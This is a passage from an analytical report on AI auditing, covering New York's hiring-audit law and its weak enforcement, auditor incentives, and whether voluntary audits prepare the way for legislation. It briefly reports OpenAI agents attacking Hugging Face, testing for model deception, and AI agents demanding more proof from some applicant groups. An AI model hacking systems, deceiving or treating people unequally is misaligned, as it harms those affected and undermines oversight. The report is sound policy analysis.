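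The self-selection is far from complete, however, because employers do publish some unfavourable figures, at least when these appear among many favourable ones. Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger set of audits over a longer period and found that 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because the earlier figure is a share of ratios, not of audits. If one of an audit's 20 ratios is below 0.8, only 5% of its ratios are low, but the whole audit counts towards the 53%.

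### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although the law does not cover all such software.

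In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. When the researchers applied their formula to audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes, for each ratio, that all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Because the results depend so heavily on the missing data, the published ratios are weak evidence of whether the true ratios were below 0.8.

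Some audits provided almost no information about real applicants. The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when an employer has too few records for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such an audit cannot detect bias in the tool because it does not measure how the tool treats real people.

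Most reports used records of real applicants, often pooled from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or has never used the tool before. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted reports on HireVue tools with many identical results, probably because their auditor used the same underlying analysis. Pooling gives small employers enough data for a meaningful test, but it usually prevents job-seekers from telling how much of a company's audit concerns that company.

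The law requires employers to disclose when they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits. More than half the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some employers may have stopped using the tool. Some employers erased the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address.

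Some of the trouble came from the data. Vendors often hold it, but the law gives them no duties. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the "only adversarial" party and that getting the data took an aggressive approach. Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers blocked access. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. DCWP forbids audits based on guesses about people's sex or race, but auditors said that the practice persisted. One auditor also said that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows with the best results.

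Audit washing continued after audits became compulsory. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another company's audit marked every result green, or "clear", based on test data alone.

### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they examined the same companies.

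Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of how the review worked in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article for DCI, a consultancy that itself carries out these audits. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison shows that DCWP missed problems among the employers most visibly trying to comply, but it does not cover those that published no audit. DCWP declined to investigate all 17 fully, and nobody has established how many were real breaches.

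DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. Job-seekers can complain only if they realise that an employer used a covered tool without an audit or notice, which is hard to discover when the employer discloses nothing. Filing a complaint was also difficult. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

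The agency also had a workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for expert help, but it used neither to judge whether the 32 companies complied. Wright and colleagues had blamed the law for giving DCWP no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's findings, the law does allow proactive enforcement, but DCWP rarely attempted it. If the Comptroller is right, enforcement was weak partly because DCWP chose not to use the power it had.

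DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical advice on the audits and checks on whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those two refusals leave the biggest gap in enforcement, because an employer that has never published an audit is still unlikely to attract attention.

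### Signs of change in 2026

Samuel Levine became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. He previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In a November warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described the administration's strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws against technology companies.

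This could make the audits matter more, since DCWP's main excuse was a lack of resources. But Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and other worker protections, so the agency has to divide its attention between those and hiring audits. A larger budget alone would not help investigators identify an employer that has quietly decided the definition doesn't cover its software.

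The duties have changed little, if at all. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the same yearly audit, public summary and notice. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not amend the audit law.

### Did compulsion fail, or only this law?

A defender of voluntary audits could argue from this evidence that legal mandates fail too. Employers with bad results still stay silent, companies still advertise weak audits, and nobody has to act on the findings. The causes are not unique to New York, since any law that could impose costs on an industry will attract lobbying, and any duty to publish evidence of bias will make company lawyers nervous. On this view, the city added fines and paperwork without fixing the faults of self-directed audits.

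The other reading is that New York never really made the audit compulsory. An employer can decide without anyone's approval that the law does not apply to it, and for two years the regulator hardly checked. In practice, the employer can decline the audit about as easily as a company that never had a duty to do one. Most of the faults also come from particular choices in the law. Legislators could have covered every tool that ranks applicants, however much weight employers say they give the ranking. They could also have required employers to send each audit to a public register, given DCWP a list of who was covered, or required vendors to hand over data.

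The second reading fits the evidence better. Employers cited the definition as their reason for not having an audit, and the Comptroller found specific failures in complaint handling that a competent agency could fix. Other audit laws are also harder to avoid in this way, since Illinois defines its large AI developers by computing power and revenue, and the EU defines its largest platforms by their number of users. But defenders of voluntary audits are still partly right, because New York's experience shows why a badly drafted mandate fails, not that a well-drafted one would make hiring fairer. A stricter law would also have to address the risk of lawsuits, because an employer that expects its own audit to be used against it has a reason to hide the result, however clear the duty is.

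Even this weak law made figures from 116 audits public in a roughly common format, and outsiders used them to find errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had persuaded clients to document their AI systems properly and to give more staff a say in how the company used them. One described the law as a flawed first attempt that would make later ones better. These auditors sell the services they were praising, and none of the three studies measured whether rejected applicants fared any better. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

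### Harms that the ratio does not measure

The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability, pregnancy or religion, although applicants can face discrimination on any of these grounds. Consumer Reports describes a tutoring company that settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A New York audit of that software would not have had to examine age.

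Adding disability to the list of categories would help less than one might expect, because disabilities differ so much that an average can conceal a tool that is unusable for some people. Suppose 1,000 people take a video interview scored by software, and 150 of them have a disability. The software passes 60 of those 150 (40%) and 357 of the other 850 (42%), which gives a comfortable impact ratio of 0.95. Yet it might have rejected all ten applicants with a stammer. Many applicants also will not tell an employer about a disability. An auditor would learn more by asking people who stammer to try the interview, and by checking whether applicants who ask for another format get one in time. ORCAA did some of this at HireVue when it interviewed organisations that represent neuro-atypical candidates.

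The ratio also doesn't measure whether the scores are valid. A comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the draft audit equated bias with differences in scores without considering their validity. Software that scored a large pool of applicants at random would probably have ratios close to 1, even though it would treat all of them badly. Consumer Reports mentions a journalist who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received six out of nine for her English. An ethical audit could examine whether the employer has any good reason to judge people this way. The voluntary audits of HireVue and pymetrics didn't examine this either.

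Other harms occur before or around the decisions that the auditor counts. The law does not apply when software searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, so a tool that rarely shows a vacancy to older women or black men needs no audit. A newer problem is that AI agents handling applications may seek more proof when a candidate belongs to a particular group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests for this, among other things, using invented profiles with different names. Two groups might have equal selection rates even if one had to supply twice as many references, and current New York audits do not measure this difference.

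The city's rules set only the minimum calculations, so auditors are free to examine these matters too, and some do assess how a client governs its AI. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported figures only for the categories that the law names. Most employers evidently bought just the audit they were required to have. A broader one would depend on an employer, a vendor or a customer being willing to pay for it.

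## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the audited company can be trusted

New York's law requires an independent auditor, but the employer chooses and pays that auditor, as AstraZeneca did for its voluntary audit. An auditor therefore still has a reason to please the client when the audit is compulsory. Evidence from other industries suggests that this arrangement, often called "auditee pays", can badly distort findings. An AI company can also influence auditors it does not pay, because it controls what they see.

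### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court had introduced compulsory yearly audits of highly polluting plants there in 1996. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and air emissions.

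The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and to renew their certification every two years. Auditors could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

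The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. Auditors put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of the readings as within the legal limit.

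### What changed when plants lost control of the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
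2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

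The reform reduced false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued at the reformed plants, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal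 limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. That fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. Auditors did report noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, but the researchers had not randomised the timing of that change. They expected the parts to reinforce one another, and a simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why. An auditor who cares only about money will soften a report if:

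q × F > d × A

An auditor has a financial reason to report honestly when dA is greater than qF, where q is the chance that an honest bad report loses the client, F is the future income from that client, d is the chance that somebody discovers the auditor softened a report, and A is the value of remaining accredited. Suppose F is $2 million, q is 50%, A is $8 million and d is 5%. Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million in expected income, while dishonesty costs only $400,000. Backchecks that raised d to 20% would increase the cost of dishonesty to $1.6 million, enough to keep the auditor honest. Random assignment lowers q instead, because a company that cannot choose its auditor cannot drop one either. Higher fees do little on their own, because they raise both F and A.

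### What carries over to AI

A second team can re-measure some findings about AI in much the same way. If an auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.85 for 5,000 job applications, a second team working from the same records should get the same figure. Even a quick check would have caught the impossible ratios above 1 in New York's published audits. A second team could also repeat tests of a model's error rates if the company had kept the version the first auditor tested.

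Many conclusions in an ethical audit can't be checked against an agreed unit and a legal limit, as measurements of airborne particles can. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate or whether it has struck a fair balance between privacy and accuracy. If a regulator cut the pay of auditors who disagreed with a second opinion, they would learn to give whichever answer seemed most conventional. It would be better for the second team to check whether the auditor did the tests in the report, left out unfavourable results or drew conclusions that the evidence does not support. That would catch fabrication and selective reporting, but not a scope that the company had made too narrow from the start.

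Random assignment would also be harder, because AI auditors are few and specialised. An expert in hiring bias may know nothing about biological weapons, so a regulator might have only two or three suitable auditors for some audits.

Two other features of Gujarat limit the comparison. The regulator there acted on violations, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. More honest reports might have changed much less under a regulator as passive as New York's. The reform also did nothing about the roughly 30% of plants in each group that filed no audit in a typical year, usually because they considered themselves exempt. Most employers in New York gave the same reason when researchers asked about missing audits.

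### Credit ratings, where the product is an opinion

Credit ratings are closer to ethical audits than pollution readings are, because a rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay, and nobody can verify it when it is issued. Researchers have instead compared raters with different incentives. Duflo and colleagues summarise two such studies from 2011.

Strobl and Xia studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the obligations more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

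Neither study was an experiment, so something other than money may explain part of the differences. But together they suggest that payment can influence opinions as well as measurements. Regulators could make a similar comparison in AI by having two auditors assess the same systems, with only one paid by the company. A single disagreement would prove little, but if the company-paid auditors were regularly more lenient, and most lenient towards their biggest clients, that would be strong evidence that payment was biasing them.

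Finance has mostly adopted milder remedies than Gujarat's. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect payment upfront, so that a client who disliked a rating would still have paid for it. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, but this did not become law. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

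American law restricts the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients. An auditor who also gives advice has more income to lose and may later have to judge the results of that advice. AI auditing often mixes the two roles. For example, ORCAA worked with HireVue on a list of repairs, so a second ORCAA audit would have partly assessed ORCAA's own recommendations. A ban on advice would remove this conflict, but also the problem-solving conversations that made the audits of HireVue and AstraZeneca useful. A workable compromise might let one auditor suggest repairs and require a different auditor to check them.

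### Control without payment

Some frontier AI auditors don't accept money from the companies they assess. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the investigators took no payment.

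OpenAI still had considerable influence over the investigation. Its agreement with the investigators covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to the opening of the investigators' report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days.

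OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they pointed out. They also disclosed that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback (METR, 2026). Companies can often correct real mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues want them to have a structured opportunity to do so. But the auditor should have the last word on emphasis and tone, because they affect how serious a finding sounds.

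A company can later cite a narrow investigation in response to broader questions. When US Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about its security incidents, the company referred him to the METR and Redwood assessment, among other documents. He called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. It will accept no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but if it found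 that one of them regularly deceived people, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In return, Transluce can publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its four-month assessment. This right lets readers judge how much confidence the conclusions deserve, but it doesn't give the auditor more evidence.

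Companies also want a say over when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Delay makes sense when a finding would show attackers how to break in, but there is less reason for it when a finding shows that a product treats some users unfairly. A fixed limit, like the 30 days pymetrics had to fix problems, prevents indefinite delay.

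In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the November programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but he welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

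### What auditors gain from cooperation

Defenders of voluntary audits reply that cooperation gives auditors better access. The OpenAI agreements support this to some extent, since Transluce will be able to read models' unedited reasoning and internal evaluations that outsiders have generally not seen. METR considered it very valuable for companies to involve independent researchers early, as OpenAI did while it was still working out what had happened. A company that resents its auditor might hand over the required documents without helping the auditor understand them.

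But auditors can get good access without being chosen or paid by the company. The assigned auditors in Gujarat could enter the plants because the state required an audit, and the Illinois law entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need. The reply is therefore a better argument against hostile audits than against independent payment. It is strongest for information that is hard to obtain by law, such as an engineer's private doubts about a test, which auditors hear only if employees feel free to talk to them.

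### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk to auditors. In early October 2026, news broke that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

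OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It described a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

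Korbak, however, says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

The other two cases have less to do with auditing. Balesni was working with other organisations on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. She had received this access for recruiting,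 and the IT department had not removed it despite her request.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing the specific allegations. Both accounts of Korbak's case could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while giving an auditor information it needed. METR published its report in late August, before the dismissals, so they cannot have changed its findings. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR as one of the four organisations in the November programme.

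Their other fear, that employees will now be afraid to speak, is harder to test because there is no record of the conversations people avoid. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. That would be useful whichever account is correct, because employees who don't know what the rules allow have good reason to tell an auditor as little as possible.

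### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with payment, access and fear of retaliation. The main options compare as follows:

| Remedy | What it would change | Where it stands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment pool** | The auditor's fee no longer comes directly from the client | Gujarat tried it; Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives to "auditee pays" | The company may still choose a lenient auditor |
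| **Assignment by a regulator** | The company cannot shop around or dismiss the auditor | Researchers did the assigning in Gujarat | Few AI auditors are qualified, and a regulator can choose badly |
| **Cooling-off periods** | Auditors cannot go straight to a job at the company, or the reverse | Brundage and colleagues propose them; OpenAI's protocols cover them | They do not affect repeat contracts, and they shrink a small pool of experts |
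| **Legal protection for researchers** | Companies have less power to punish honest criticism | Brundage and colleagues propose it for auditors | It does not give anyone access |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result | Audits begin in 2028 | The developer still picks the auditor |
| **California AB 1405** | Auditors must follow independence rules or risk removal from the registry | Registration becomes compulsory in 2029 | The client still picks the auditor |

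A payment pool would be affordable for frontier AI. At about $1 million each, yearly audits of ten developers would cost $10 million, and repeating two in full would add $2 million. The harder problem is political, because companies would have to pay for auditors they could not choose. The Gujarat experiment did not test whether companies would accept this, since the researchers raised the pool's money themselves.

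Legal protection has to cover both outside auditors and company employees. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" that would shield outside auditors and researchers acting in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practices. Employees need separate protection from retaliation. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for this in June 2024, saying that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies. A law could let staff answer an approved auditor's questions while still forbidding them to share the model itself or the details of its security.

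The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would give the company much less control over the scope of the investigation, which a payment pool alone would not do.

The Illinois rules prevent the crudest abuse, a bonus for a favourable report. But the audits are yearly, so an auditor who charges the same fee whatever it finds may still worry about next year's contract. In the earlier model, the Illinois rules barely change q or F. California's rules change the other side of the inequality, because a dishonest auditor can lose its registration. But the state relies largely on complaints to discover misconduct, and few people outside the company will see enough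 of an audit to complain. Illinois could reduce the pressure on auditors by having a public body assign them, or by requiring multi-year appointments that the developer cannot end early. Random backchecks would help in both states, at least for findings that a second auditor can reproduce.

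## Whether voluntary auditing prepares the way for law or delays it

A law would have to require payment pools, assigned auditors and random backchecks, because few companies would agree to them voluntarily. The dispute over voluntary audits is therefore partly about the political question of whether the audits make such a law more or less likely.

Supporters expect voluntary audits to prepare the way for law. A few companies hire auditors, who work out which documents to ask for and which tests to run. The auditors train staff and publish their methods, and a standards body eventually turns the methods that work into a standard. Legislators can then refer to a tested standard instead of inventing one, and can expect people to know how to apply it. By then, some companies that already pay for audits may welcome a law that makes their competitors do the same.

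Critics expect voluntary audits to pre-empt legislation. As pressure for a law builds, companies announce audits of their own. Voters, campaigners and busy legislators see companies dealing with the problem and move on to other causes. If legislators do act later, they start from the companies' scheme, so the law may require little that the companies don't already do. Even sincere and thorough audits could have this effect, as could ethics washing.

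Voluntary auditing can both prepare the way for a law and delay it. Audits might delay a law by five years but also make it better, and the net effect would then depend on how much harm AI systems do in the meantime.

### Experiments with voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

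This experimental evidence is the most direct evidence for pre-emption, because an experiment can separate the effect of a voluntary programme from other influences on whether a law passes. But an official who shows less interest in a law during an experiment might still vote for it, and the programmes concerned the environment rather than AI.

The finding about participation is a problem for defenders of voluntary audits. Audits miss the worst systems if only responsible companies join, but getting every company to join may do the most to discourage a law.

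Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reached a different result in two studies of contested business practices, such as the sale of cage-free eggs. They found that a company's announcement that it will adopt a practice can increase public support for a law requiring it, although the effect depends on people's political views. An announcement may reassure people already worried about a problem but alert others to it. If so, audits of hiring software, which many applicants don't know exists, could increase the demand for law.

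The closest evidence about AI comes from a survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). In most of its statistical models, people who trusted the industry more were less likely to support AI regulation, whether mild or strict. Audits that raised trust in companies might therefore weaken support for law. But this is a correlation, and people who dislike regulation in general may tend to trust companies.

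### Volunteering just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain pre-emption with an economic model of pollution. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. If they do campaign, companies lobby against them and the government settles on a rule. Consumers stay out of politics if:

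benefit of the voluntary measures ≥ benefit they would have after winning a law − cost of campaigning

Companies therefore have a reason to volunteer just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble. A simplified version with invented figures shows how much that is. Suppose that companies have volunteered nothing, and that a campaign would win a law worth $10 million to the public. The law would cost companies $10 million to obey, and they would spend another $1 million fighting it. If they have already volunteered protection worth v, a campaign would add less, but the total would still come to slightly more: $10 million + 0.25v. To prevent a campaign, companies must offer:

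v = ($10 million − cost of campaigning) ÷ 0.75

| Cost of campaigning | Voluntary protection needed | What happens | Public's net benefit | Net benefit if companies could not volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$1 million** | $12 million | Companies prefer to fight, and the public wins the law | $9 million | $9 million |
| **$2.5 million** | $10 million | Companies volunteer | $10 million | $7.5 million |
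| **$4 million** | $8 million | Companies volunteer | $8 million | $6 million |
| **$12 million** | None | Companies do nothing, and nobody campaigns | $0 | $0 |

When campaigning costs $4 million, the public gets weaker protection than a law would provide, but is still $2 million better off because it avoids the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that if companies pre-empt a law, both they and consumers do better than they would have under a law passed without any voluntary measures. The proof assumes that neither side's lobbying greatly changes how well the other's works.

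The model also implies that lower campaign costs can leave the public worse off. When the cost of campaigning falls from $2.5 million to $1 million, the public's net benefit drops from $10 million to $9 million, because companies stop trying to prevent a law they now expect anyway. Maxwell and colleagues are therefore wary of government subsidies for consumer campaigns. They would also let companies coordinate their voluntary measures, since this makes beneficial pre-emption more common.

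Two of the model's assumptions, that voluntary measures are binding and that the public can see them, are hard to satisfy in AI. A company can usually rewrite its own safety policy, and outsiders can seldom check whether it follows the policy. A contract or a legal penalty for broken promises would help make the policy binding, and a published third-party audit would help outsiders check compliance. A self-directed audit may do neither, so the argument that pre-emption can benefit the public gives it little support.

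The model also treats consumers as identical, although AI often harms people who would find it especially hard to campaign. The situation of rejected job applicants who never learn that software screened them resembles the case in the last row of the table, where companies have no reason to volunteer anything. Being better off than after a costly political fight is also a low standard, because Maxwell and colleagues show that, where consumers outnumber companies, the fight produces less protection than would be best for society. Voluntary measures can produce even less.

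Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release was unregulated in the United States. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. After allowing for differences such as income and population, they found that companies released less per dollar of output in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This fits the theory that companies clean up when they fear a law, though states with many conservationists may differ in other ways. Companies also had to disclose their releases from 1987, which made it easier for campaigners to find out how much they released. Much of the voluntary reduction may therefore be due to a legal duty to publish.

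Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model how such a conflict develops over time. When a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to pre-empt it. Egorov and Harstad find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. These delays matter more in AI if systems spread to millions of people during them.

Voluntary schemes may also appear because a law has no chance of passing. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements, a weak tool, when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. In that case the agreement does not delay a law, and critics should compare it with no protection at all rather than with an ideal law.

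Delaying a law could also weaken voluntary audits. Toffel, Short and Ouellet analysed 31,915 audits that checked whether workplaces in 43 countries followed private codes of labour standards. Workplaces complied best in countries with binding commitments to protect workers, a free press and active campaign groups. These countries differ from others in many ways, but the pattern suggests that private audits work better alongside strong laws than in place of them.

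### From company frameworks to California's SB 53

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, when no law required them to. The frameworks described how each company would test its models for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found any. In 2025, California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. According to CalMatters, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

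Voluntary safety plans appear to have prepared the way for California's law, because the law made them mandatory and refers to the industry's own methods. But the fact that the plans came first does not prove that they led to the law. California might have required safety plans even if no company had written one, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. Incidents also create pressure for laws. When Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, cited that week's news about the dangers of AI agents in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

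SB 53 also fits the critics' prediction that a law will copy the industry's terms. An earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit of whether each developer followed its framework, with the results going to the attorney general. The final law kept the framework requirement but dropped the audit. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the maximum fine for a catastrophic event fell from $10 million in the original draft to $1 million, and that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier after fierce industry opposition. Ordinary lobbying could explain these concessions even if voluntary frameworks had no influence.

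In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Transparency Coalition reports that state lawmakers are using it as a baseline for binding standards. This supports the argument that voluntary standards prepare the way for law, but a public body wrote this one. It is weaker evidence that legislators will adopt good standards from companies or the auditors they hire.

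### Why audit duties kept disappearing from bills

SB 53 was one of several California bills to lose an audit requirement. A July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three others from 2025 whose earlier versions required independent audits, two on chatbots and one on bias in healthcare. The committee's staff suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit, what standards auditors had to apply and how to ensure their independence.

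In a letter opposing a bill on AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standards and resources. If this was their real objection, voluntary audits should make laws easier to pass, because they build the profession that the groups said was missing. But the Chamber later opposed SB 813, which was meant to help fill the gap, unless legislators amended it. It argued that a seven-person commission could not have the expertise to oversee standards for every industry. TechNet opposed the bill outright and warned of conflicting rules in different states. Both objections have some merit, but they show that better standards alone may not end opposition to audit laws.

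Virginia's licensing study could support either side. The state's General Assembly wants it to cover how other states assess whether AI models meet industry standards, so existing practice will help shape any law that results. But if the study doesn't lead to a law, it will have been a delay.

### What AI companies want from audit laws

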